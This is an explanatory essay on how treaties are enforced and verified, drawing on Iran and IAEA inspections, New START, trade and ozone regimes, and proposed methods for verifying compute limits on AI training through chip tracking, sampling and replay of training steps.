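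Russia and China reject this, arguing that the Council's resolution on the deal expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's involvement ended with it. Iran adds that the Europeans had no standing to complain because they had broken their own commitments, according to the Tehran Times article *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*. The British ambassador answered that all UN members, including Iran, must carry out the sanctions resolutions. No court has automatic jurisdiction to decide who is right.

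The dispute has practical effects because the sanctions need people to run them. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that the Council's sanctions committee had no chair, had no appointed panel of experts, and had not met in the year since the Council restored it. According to Press TV's *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026), the two states vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate on 17 September 2026. The snapback mechanism had restored the sanctions without giving Russia or China a chance to veto them, but it didn't stop either state from blocking the people who would monitor the sanctions or from treating the sanctions as void.

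### Iran's second referral

On 9 September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, including at the damaged sites. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's Board adopted a resolution asking for reports on the location, quantity and enrichment of its uranium. In January 2026 the agency warned that without information and access it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Iran replied that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards impossible. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, during American-Iranian negotiations.

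On 10 June 2026 the Board demanded that Iran account for its uranium and admit the inspectors. It also declared that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted material to weapons. That finding is enough for a referral, but the Board still did not refer the case. The 2025 finding had concerned undeclared sites, whereas this one concerned uranium that inspectors used to count regularly.

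A week later the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site while IAEA inspectors watched. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, almost fifteen months after its first finding. Russia, China and Niger voted against it, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

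| Date | Body | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA Board | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | IAEA Board | Iran must account for its uranium and admit inspectors | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA Board | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 September 2026 | Security Council | Hold a meeting on the sanctions committee | 11 | 2 | 2 |
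| 27 October 2026 | Security Council | Hold a meeting on the referral | 11 | 2 | 2 |

The vote count for 10 September comes from ABNA24's *Russia and China Reject Efforts to Revive UN Sanctions Mechanism Against Iran*, and the count for 27 October comes from the Iranian newspaper Kayhan. Russia and China opposed both meetings but could not veto them because the votes were procedural, though they could veto any measures that followed. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

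When the Board met again in November, inspectors had visited only one Iranian facility in the previous quarter, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Before the first strikes, the IAEA had estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60% at 440.9 kg. That contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and the agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one weapon. Nobody outside Iran can now verify where all of the stock is.

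The attacks badly damaged or destroyed Iran's three enrichment plants, and the IAEA, observing remotely, has seen no sign that Iran is rebuilding them. But the attacks also ended the inspections that had measured Iran's stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. So governments that use force against a state suspected of cheating may know less about its programme afterwards than they did before.

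### Whether a state must admit inspectors while under attack

Western governments argue that Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force and contains no exception for war. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, agrees, and told the Security Council in October that legal obligations "cannot be unilaterally suspended under any circumstances", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports that the American envoy Jennifer Locetta also said inspectors had worked in Ukraine throughout a worse war. On this view, if a state could close its sites whenever it felt threatened, it would be free to build a bomb during any crisis.

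Iran, Russia and China say that the attacks created the problem. In a joint statement to the Board in November, they demanded that the attacks and threats end, with credible guarantees against new ones, before inspections fully resume. They also complained that IAEA warnings preceded each round of attacks and that the attackers used them as a justification. Al-Ahed News' *Iran, China, Russia Set Conditions for Resuming IAEA Inspections* reports the statement, which cites the inspections at Bushehr as proof of Iran's good faith. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects normal IAEA inspections under abnormal conditions* reports that Iran's mission in Vienna also objects to the United States sitting on the Board that judges Iran.

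The attacks explain only part of Iran's non-compliance, though its foreign ministry spokesman blamed them for all of it in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The Board made its first finding before the attacks began, about questions that Iran had failed to answer for years. The attacks help explain why inspectors cannot enter the bombed plants. International law excuses a state when an outside force makes performance materially impossible, and a collapsed hall containing unexploded bombs might qualify. That excuse does not obviously cover a written report on where the uranium is. Iran also cannot treat its refusal as lawful retaliation, because a state may take countermeasures only against the state that wronged it. Iran owes its cooperation to the IAEA and to all the other parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most of which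 took no part in the attacks.

The risk that inspection results could guide air strikes is a more serious objection. The Board wants Iran to report where it keeps its enriched uranium and its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. The agency's reports go to the Board and the Security Council. The United States, which has bombed Iran and threatens to do so again, is a member of both. One government could use a list of these locations to confirm that nothing is missing, and another could use it to choose targets. Even without new access, the IAEA has publicly said it believes more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium remains at a single site.

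Iraq's experience gives states reason to fear that inspections will help their enemies spy on them or attack them. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used inspections by UNSCOM, the UN commission for disarming Iraq, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. Scott Ritter, an American former chief inspector at UNSCOM, said that information from the inspections had helped to choose targets for the bombing of December 1998. UNSCOM depended on governments to lend it staff and equipment, which made it easy to exploit. The IAEA employs its own inspectors, and no public evidence shows that they passed secrets to Israel or the United States. But the agency's regular reports could help military planners even if nobody leaks anything.

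The argument is weaker for the buildings that the United States and Israel have already bombed, since they know where those are. A state hiding a bomb programme would also make this argument, and inspectors can't tell from outside whether a state fears an attack or is concealing a breach. Secrecy can also endanger an honest state, because its enemies may assume the worst and strike. An Iranian official could reply that in 2003 the inspectors reported no evidence of a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and two governments invaded anyway.

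A deal could reduce the danger by making the information less useful to an attacker. If inspectors watched Iran dilute its enriched uranium, as envisaged in the June memorandum, the location of the material would matter much less afterward. Grossi has said that the agency is open to Iran's legitimate security concerns and has suggested returning to the Cairo agreement. But no inspection body can promise a member that it will not be bombed. Iran has made that promise a condition for letting the inspectors in, and it can come only from the governments that could carry out the bombing.

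### How much four crises can show

Inspection looks less effective than it is when people judge it only by its crises. In its history, the IAEA Board has found six states in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Many of the other states with comprehensive agreements have little or no nuclear material to inspect. In the rest, inspectors routinely count material and check seals, and newspapers rarely report it. The cases of Romania and Libya are less well known because both governments had already decided to disclose their violations when the Board acted.

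The record of the majority of states, which have had no such crisis, is also hard to interpret. Some never wanted nuclear weapons and would have gone without them even if no inspector had visited. Others may be cheating undetected. Before 1991, Iraq looked like a routine case. Inspectors regularly visited its declared material while it ran a secret weapons programme. The four crises therefore can't establish how often states comply or how much of that compliance is due to inspection.

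The cases of Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran are evidence of what international inspection can do against a government that has decided to refuse it. Inspectors and their laboratories detected false declarations in North Korea and Iran, and executive boards formally found breaches despite opposition from Russia or China. But a board's vote alone did not open a closed site in any of the four cases. Access came through a bargain in North Korea and a new government in Syria. In Iraq it took a military defeat, an embargo and a Security Council with no permanent member willing to protect the government.

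All four governments were weaker than the permanent members of the Security Council and had no veto. An executive board, where no state has a veto, could in principle find the United States or China in breach of a treaty it had joined. The case would then go to the Security Council, where the accused government could veto any measures against it.

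## How reciprocity and exclusion replace a police force

Most treaties have no police force and rely instead on other states to withdraw cooperation from a violator. Even a permanent member of the Security Council, which can veto sanctions against itself, cannot veto another government's decision to do this. Under reciprocity, other states stop following the rule in their dealings with the state that broke it. Under exclusion, they deny that state some benefit of cooperation, and the benefit may have little to do with the rule.

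### When it pays to cheat

Suppose two rivals have agreed to limit a weapon. Each keeps to the limit every year unless it catches the other cheating, after which cooperation ends for good. Game theorists call this a repeated game, because what a state does today affects how the other side behaves tomorrow. Whether cheating pays depends on four numbers:

- g is the one-time gain from cheating.
- p is the chance that the other side detects it.
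- L is what the cheat loses in every later year once cooperation has ended.
- d is the weight the state gives to next year compared with this year, between 0 and 1.

If d is 0.9, a loss of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today, the same loss a year later counts as 0.81, and so on. The whole series d + d² + d³ + … adds up to d/(1 − d), which here is 9. The cheat suffers these losses only if the other side finds out. A state that looks only at its own gains and losses will therefore keep the rule if

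g ≤ p × L × d/(1 − d).

Suppose d = 0.9 and L = 1. If the other side has a 50% chance of detecting a breach, the state keeps the rule as long as cheating would gain it no more than 4.5. If the chance is 10%, the limit falls to 0.9. A breach worth 3 would therefore tempt the state at 10% but not at 50%. Inspectors cannot punish anyone, but they can deter such a breach by making the other side more likely to detect it. The same condition applies to a state that plans to cheat every year until someone catches it, because it faces the same gain and the same risk each time.

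Inspectors have little influence over the other three numbers. Detection deters nobody if the other states then do nothing, as the Security Council did when vetoes protected Syria. If they respond to only one detected breach in five, a 50% chance of detection deters no more than a 10% chance with a certain response, and the tolerable gain is again 0.9. A government that expects to lose power soon may also care little about the future. With d at 0.5 and a 50% chance of detection, it would cheat for any gain above 0.5. An expiry date has a similar effect. If cooperation has only one more year to run, a state that cheats risks losing 0.9 in total instead of 9.

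The formula also assumes that the victim of a breach can still retaliate. If a single breach gives the cheat too large a lead for that, L is zero and even a small gain is worth taking. Detection helps only if it comes within the breakout time, the time from the start of a breach to the completion of whatever is prohibited. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing a breach in any given month, they have a 72% chance of noticing a year-long breach before it is complete, but only a 27% chance if the breach takes three months.

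An honest state may cheat first, or never sign, if it thinks a rival could gain a decisive lead by cheating. People disagree about whether a secretly trained AI model could give any state such a lead, but a government that merely fears it could has less reason to trust the treaty. The large nuclear powers have an easier problem, because if one of them secretly adds fifty warheads to more than a thousand, the other can still destroy its cities.

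### Inspections between Washington and Moscow

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty stationed inspectors outside two missile factories and gave each side a quota of short-notice inspections at other sites: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, but the ban on the missiles had no end date. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty. Within weeks the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have forbidden. The old inspections might not have caught the Russian missile, since they covered only declared sites.

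The New START treaty, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. According to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), ten of these were for sites with deployed weapons and eight for sites with only non-deployed ones. The earlier START I treaty had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that one inspection of a site with deployed weapons under New START gathered information that had taken two under START I.

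Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START negotiations, told senators that inspections would let each side know the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. The timing of inspections was also reciprocal. Rose Gottemoeller of the State Department told the magazine and other reporters after the first year that when the Russians announced an inspection, the Americans often announced one of their own about a day later.

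The United States and Russia had carried out 328 New START inspections by February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), published by the American Society of International Law. All took place before March 2020, when both governments halted inspections because of the pandemic. Nine years at the full quota would make 324, so they must have used nearly every visit they were allowed. Each government opened its missile bases because it wanted to see the other's, and no international body compelled it to.

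The arrangement broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. In August 2022 the United States announced an inspection, and Russia responded by exempting all its facilities from inspection. It argued that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States, so only the Americans would be able to inspect. The State Department denied this and in January 2023 formally accused Russia of breaking the treaty. On 21 February President Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his foreign ministry said that Russia would keep to the numerical limits.

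The United States called the suspension invalid and retaliated in kind. In March it stopped sending Russia its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces, and in June it stopped its daily notifications. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, defended these steps by citing "the principle of reciprocity". Russia did not resume its participation. L in the formula was small, because Russia had already given up its own inspections of American bases and apparently cared less about the data than about its quarrel with Washington.

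The warhead limits seem to have lasted longer than the inspections. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said they continued to observe the limits. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Without inspections the United States could not verify this figure precisely, but the State Department thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of that year. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the department also said any earlier excess had not been militarily significant. Both governments still had satellites, and each knew the other could load more warheads onto its missiles if it saw a reason to. Reciprocity may have kept the numbers down even though it failed to reopen the bases to inspectors, but nobody outside Russia can confirm that.

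New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had proposed an extension, but President Trump declined it, called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said he wanted a new agreement that includes China, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). AP's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda* notes that China has less reason to accept limits because it has about 600 warheads, while the US and Russia have more than 5,000 each. A state far behind its rivals gains little from an agreement to keep everyone at current levels. When the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

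### Exclusion

States cannot sensibly enforce some rules by retaliating in kind. If one government tortures its citizens, another cannot sensibly respond by torturing its own. If a treaty limits AI training because large models might be dangerous, a state that retaliates by training a larger one adds to the danger. To enforce these rules, other states have to withhold something other than their own compliance.

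Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, argue that international law is enforced mainly through outcasting, in which states deny a violator the benefits of membership in an international institution. They accept, for the sake of argument, the sceptics' claim that law needs enforcement, but deny that the enforcer must use violence or belong to the legal system's own staff. Medieval Iceland, for example, had no police. An outlaw lost the protection of the law, and private people carried out the enforcement. International institutions similarly leave enforcement to states.

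International mail is a plain example of enforcement by exclusion. Members of the Universal Postal Union deliver one another's mail, and its rules have allowed them to stop serving a country that blocks mail in transit. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A healthy ozone layer benefits every country, including those that keep producing the chemicals, so members cannot withhold that benefit from a country that cheats. The negotiators therefore restricted trade, which members could withhold. Article 4 forbids members to trade the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave countries that wanted to keep buying from members or selling to them a reason to join. Members can also suspend the trading rights of a country that joins and then breaks the rules.

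The World Trade Organization (WTO) enforces its rules through authorised retaliation. If one member illegally blocks another's exports, the injured state can bring a complaint. If it wins and the offender does not comply, the injured state may withdraw trade concessions up to an amount that the WTO approves. For example, a country that loses $100 million a year to an illegal tariff on its steel might put tariffs on the offender's wine and motorcycles until they cost the offender about as much. The WTO collects no money and seizes no goods, but it permits the injured state to retaliate in ways that would otherwise break WTO rules.

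These arrangements differ in who decides that a state has broken the rules and in whether the others have to act.

| | What the violator loses | Who decides | Who withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Postal Union | Mail service | Each member's postal administration | Any member that chooses to |
| WTO | Trade concessions up to an approved amount | WTO dispute bodies | Only the injured state, if it chooses to |
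| Montreal Protocol | Trade in the listed chemicals | A meeting of the members | All members, who must take part |
| CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species | Entry or exit for specimens without the right papers | Border officials, who check the papers | All members, who must take part |

Hathaway and Shapiro think these differences follow from the problem each treaty had to solve. Excluding a trading partner costs the excluders money, so they may need an obligation to do it. But domestic producers like tariffs, so governments may be too eager to punish, and a neutral ruling stops them from inventing a breach. CITES doesn't need a ruling because a customs officer can check whether the papers are there. An AI treaty would probably resemble the WTO more than CITES in this respect, since governments would dispute what the evidence meant and some would welcome an excuse to cut off a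 rival.

### What exclusion needs

Exclusion works only if the violator wants something that the others can withhold. Hathaway and Shapiro give Burma under its military government as a case where this condition was missing, because so many countries had already imposed sanctions that they had little left to take away. The IAEA had the same problem with North Korea. In June 1994 its Board suspended all technical assistance to the country, and North Korea left the agency three days later. Libya, by contrast, wanted to trade. Under UN sanctions it eventually handed over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, and the Security Council later lifted the sanctions.

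Exclusion is also easier to enforce when the violator doesn't have to cooperate. A boycott requires nothing from its target, but a port that forbids an unsafe oil tanker to sail needs police if the crew ignores the order. States that supply AI chips could stop deliveries without anyone's permission. An order to switch off chips that a country already owns would be more like the order to the tanker, because the country could ignore it.

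Powerful states are the hardest to exclude. The more a country contributes to the benefits that members share, the more the others lose by shutting it out. Antigua, a Caribbean island state, won a WTO case against American restrictions on its internet gambling companies. The arbitrator allowed it to suspend intellectual property obligations, such as copyright, worth up to $21 million a year. By 2011 Antigua had not used this right, apparently because the sum was a small fraction of what it had asked for and it depended heavily on the United States, which supplied 58% of its imports and protected the region militarily.

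A large state can also disable the procedure. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body was left with too few members to hear a case, because the United States had blocked new appointments. After that, a government that lost a case could stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that was unable to hear the appeal.

Bringing in other states helps, because Antigua and thirty trading partners could have hurt the United States far more than Antigua alone. It also adds risk. Hathaway and Shapiro warn that exclusion suspends the cooperation it is meant to restore, and that too much of it can bring down the whole system. A group that shut out the United States or China would lose much of what makes it worth joining.

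### Do states break treaties on purpose?

Relying on reciprocity and exclusion assumes that violators weigh costs and benefits and decide to cheat. The American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that violations usually don't happen this way. Governments work hard to negotiate treaties and seldom join ones they do not mean to keep. The Chayeses traced most breaches to ambiguous wording, shortages of money or skilled officials, and the time it takes to change an economy. Punishment does not help a government that misread a clause or cannot afford a laboratory. They recommended reporting, discussion and technical help instead, an approach that became known as the managerial school.

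The Montreal Protocol gives some support to those who favor helping states comply over punishing them. When a member falls behind, the others normally begin with a non-confrontational exchange. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not stop making ozone-depleting chemicals on time. The other members restricted its exports, but foreign donors also helped pay to close the factories, and production ended in 2000. Supporters of punishment can point to the export restrictions, and the case does not show whether these or the funding mattered more.

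The best-known reply came from the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states keep most of their treaties because most treaties require little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a country with no plans to build more than 100 missiles signs a limit of 120, it will comply, but the treaty will have changed nothing. States will also rarely have to punish breaches of such a treaty, because no one has a reason to break it.

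Deeper treaties are worth more, but they also increase the gain from cheating. In the repeated game above, with d = 0.9 and L = 1, a treaty holds with only about a 2% chance of detection if the gain from cheating is 0.2. If the gain is 4, the treaty needs a chance of at least 44%, or a heavier penalty. A good record with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that a deep one would hold.

The two schools partly disagree about which treaties to look at. A state that has never had a chemical weapons inspector in its factories may well need training more than threats, but the managerial remedy is less convincing for a state that knows what the rule requires. The dispute over New START inspections began as the Chayeses might have expected, with an argument about wording. The treaty allowed a party to exempt a facility temporarily, and the United States said this covered particular facilities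 with particular problems, not every base in Russia. The treaty had a joint commission to discuss such questions, but in November 2022 Russia postponed the commission's meeting four days before it was due to start, and then refused to set a new date.

A treaty limited to reporting AI accidents could probably work through help and discussion alone. A limit that stopped the leading states from training models they badly wanted would be deep in Downs and his colleagues' sense, so their argument applies fully to it. The Chayeses are still right that some apparent breaches of such a limit would be honest mistakes, and a body that ended cooperation over each one would not last long.

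### What studies of treaties have found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled evidence to test whether treaties achieve what they are meant to. The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine their results statistically, one of the researchers told Nautilus. The final analysis covered 53 treaties.

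Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters and the sea had no measurable effect overall. Some results were even the opposite of what was intended. For example, studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, suggested in *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

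Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only feature under the drafters' control that the researchers could link to better results. They found no such link for complaint, oversight or transparency procedures. This counts against the managerial school, but less clearly against inspectors. The repeated game suggests why oversight had no such link. The chance of detection is multiplied by the size of the penalty, so either may achieve little without the other. Oversight also includes committees that only read what governments choose to report. We therefore can't infer from this result how well inspectors would do if they could arrive at short notice and a finding against a state had consequences.

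The review has other limits. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, they converted them all to Z-statistics, which express a result relative to its statistical uncertainty. A large study of a tiny improvement can therefore score higher than a small study of a big one. The link with enforcement is also only a correlation. States may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding penalties to a treaty they dislike would not make them keep it, and might make them refuse to sign.

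The researchers also found larger effects in studies that measured them from the date of signature than in studies that measured them from ratification or entry into force. They concluded that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the legal obligation that follows, which is somewhat at odds with their emphasis on penalties.

The review's most important gap for AI may be that it covers only treaties among more than two countries. It leaves out INF and New START, so it doesn't show whether treaties in which two rivals inspect each other work better than the average security treaty.

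## How inspectors could check training compute

A treaty on AI training would probably limit training compute. Inspectors can't measure it directly, but they can count chips and measure time. One formula connects these quantities:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved)

Suppose the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the level above which an American executive order required developers to report training runs until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Suppose also that each chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and achieves 40% of it. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips performs 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and reaches the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, it needs about 289 days.

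The forbidden run takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so the run would use about 8% of them. If inspectors can establish what the chips did during all but 5% of those hours, the remaining hours are too few for the run. This method, called compute accounting, gets harder as the number of chips grows, because the same run takes up a smaller share of the total. At a site with a million chips, it would use only 0.8% of the year's chip-hours.

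The 40% is also an assumption. An operator who achieved 60% would need only 46 million chip-hours, so inspectors should allow for the possibility that a cheat uses chips more efficiently than the average company. A chip's peak speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones. The treaty would therefore have to specify which operations count.

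To apply the formula, inspectors have to know where the chips are, what they are doing, and whether the model a developer reports is the one it trained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how the American and Chinese governments could check these things in each other's data centres. It assumes that both governments badly want an agreement, but that either may use its full resources to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Both teams think states could eventually verify such an agreement, but warn that most of the technical methods need years of research first.

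### Where the chips are

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, while a developer could spread a large training run over many buildings. Inspectors would first locate every chip, then watch for any that move.

The accounts would resemble those for plutonium. If a state starts the year with 400,000 registered chips, imports 150,000, exports 20,000 and scraps 10,000, it should end with 520,000. If inspectors count only 515,000, then 5,000 are missing. Measurement error might explain a missing kilogram of plutonium, but it can't explain missing chips, because they are counted in whole units. The missing chips would need about 19 months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the gap matters, but inspectors would have time to investigate.

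Several kinds of evidence could feed these accounts.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cooperation needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Production figures, invoices and export papers | The number of chips each buyer should have | Chip makers and exporting states | Records exist, but they miss smuggling and resale |
| Registration | Each chip's serial number, owner and address | A list to compare with what inspectors find | Owners, who must report every move and disposal | Simple to start; needs identifiers that are hard to copy |
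| Chain of custody | Signed handovers, seals and camera footage | A record of who held each chip between factory and data centre | Makers, shippers and owners | Familiar from nuclear safeguards |
| Site visits | Physical access to the halls | A count of the chips, and cameras that show whether any leave | The host state and the operator | Could begin immediately |
| Location checks | Timed replies from chips to distant servers | The greatest distance each chip could be from a server | New or adapted chips, but no entry to the site | Needs more secure chips |
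| Power and satellite evidence | Electricity data and images from above | A rough estimate of a site's capacity | None for satellite images | Available, as supporting evidence |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away, since the signal had to travel there and back. A slow reply proves little because network traffic can delay it. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it into a decoy device near the server and ship the chip abroad.

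Electricity use gives a cruder check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, networking and cooling can roughly double that. A site with 100,000 of them therefore needs about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from the company that runs the grid. A site with 10,000 needs about 14 megawatts, as much as many factories use. Power use also doesn't show what the computers are for. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

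The negotiators would also have to decide which chips to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether a state could break an agreement with consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. Exempting small sites would save inspectors a lot of work, but Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could train one model together over the internet. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips. Undeclared sites would stay off the register unless the accounts showed that chips were missing.

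### What the declared chips are doing

A hall of 100,000 chips might be used to answer customers' questions, which a treaty would probably allow, or to train a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, all of which could help inspectors tell these uses apart.

| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Cooperation needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Traces of the code and data each chip runs | A signed account of its work | Chip makers, and owners who may have to replace old chips | Some features are on sale, but none is proven against a hostile state |
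| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Discrepancies with the declared work | Access to the operator's cables | Design stage; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors beside the chips | Power readings, plus the developer's logs | The amount of computing that the logs leave unexplained | Access to the site and a computer cluster that both sides trust | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Leads and documents | Staff willing to take the risk | Could start soon |
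| Interviews | Answers from staff | Contradictions to follow up | A host that makes its staff available | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants, hacked files | Evidence that other states may find hard to check | None | States already have the agencies |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover one another's gaps. If three independent layers each missed a breach 30% of the time, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But a government that controls access to a site can interfere with the taps and the sensors together, so the real chance of a miss would be higher. The three layers that depend on people are less vulnerable to this. An engineer may also know about a hall that was never on the list, which sensors would miss because they cover only the chips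 beside them, but nobody can predict whether any engineer will talk.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the best-known technical design. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run. An inspector would retrieve the snapshots from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run each one came from. A snapshot that fits no declared run suggests a hidden one. Because the snapshots are stored, inspectors can check training that happened months before they arrive.

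### How many chips to sample

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a share f of the chips is in breach and inspectors pick s of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)<sup>s</sup>.

If a fraction f of the chips is in breach, the chance that a randomly chosen chip complies is 1 − f, and the chance that all s chips in a sample comply is (1 − f)^s. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip in breach, inspectors need to check 59 chips if 5% are in breach and 299 if 1% are. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so in the 1% case 299 is enough for 100,000 chips or for a million.

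Inspectors can also sample past chip-hours if the chips keep snapshots. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes up about 8% of a year's chip-hours at a site with 100,000 chips, so 37 randomly chosen chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the run. Sampling suits a compute limit because any run that breaks the limit must use many chip-hours. It suits rules about training data less well, since a developer could plant a hidden behaviour in a model with only a few examples.

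The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The inspectors' list includes every chip. Sampling reveals nothing about a chip that isn't on it.
- The inspectors choose at random, and the operator can't predict the choice or swap chips afterwards.
- Examining a guilty chip always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, finding a 1% breach takes 598 chips instead of 299.
- Innocent chips never raise an alarm.

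The last assumption is the most problematic. If examinations wrongly flag 1% of compliant chips, a sample of 299 chips from a compliant site would produce about three false positives on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. Inspectors therefore need a second, more accurate test for chips that fail the first.

### Re-running part of a training run

One way to check a reported training run is to repeat part of it. The developer regularly saves the model's weights, together with the data and settings for each step. The inspectors pick a stretch of the run at random, load the weights from its start, repeat the steps and compare the result with the weights saved at the end. An operator who invented a harmless run to account for chip-hours would have no real training for the inspectors to repeat.

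Repeating a few training steps takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. If a run has 100,000 steps and 5% of them are fake, inspectors who repeat 59 randomly chosen steps have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If the run used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 chips could repeat those 59 steps in under two days.

Inspectors can't verify a training run just by repeating it from the beginning and comparing the final models. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs with different random starting weights produce different, equally valid models. Repeated short stretches of training that start from the same saved weights should agree closely, but even they may not match exactly, because computers round their results. For example, suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000 + 0.4, it rounds down to 1000 after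 each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000.8, which rounds to 1001. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so *OVIG* (2026) concludes that exact replay is difficult to use in training systems built for speed.

Inspectors could accept small differences when they repeat a training run, but then a cheat could try to hide changes within the tolerance. The company Gensyn instead made exact repetition possible for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, or weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company forced every operation into a fixed order, which slowed the computation. Anyone can now repeat any step of the run on a single ordinary computer, even one with a different make of chip, and should get exactly the same bits. These are the company's own claims, but outsiders can test them because it published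 the data, the code and the weights saved every 100 steps. The model was small, however, and no leading developer would publish its data and weights to satisfy an inspector.

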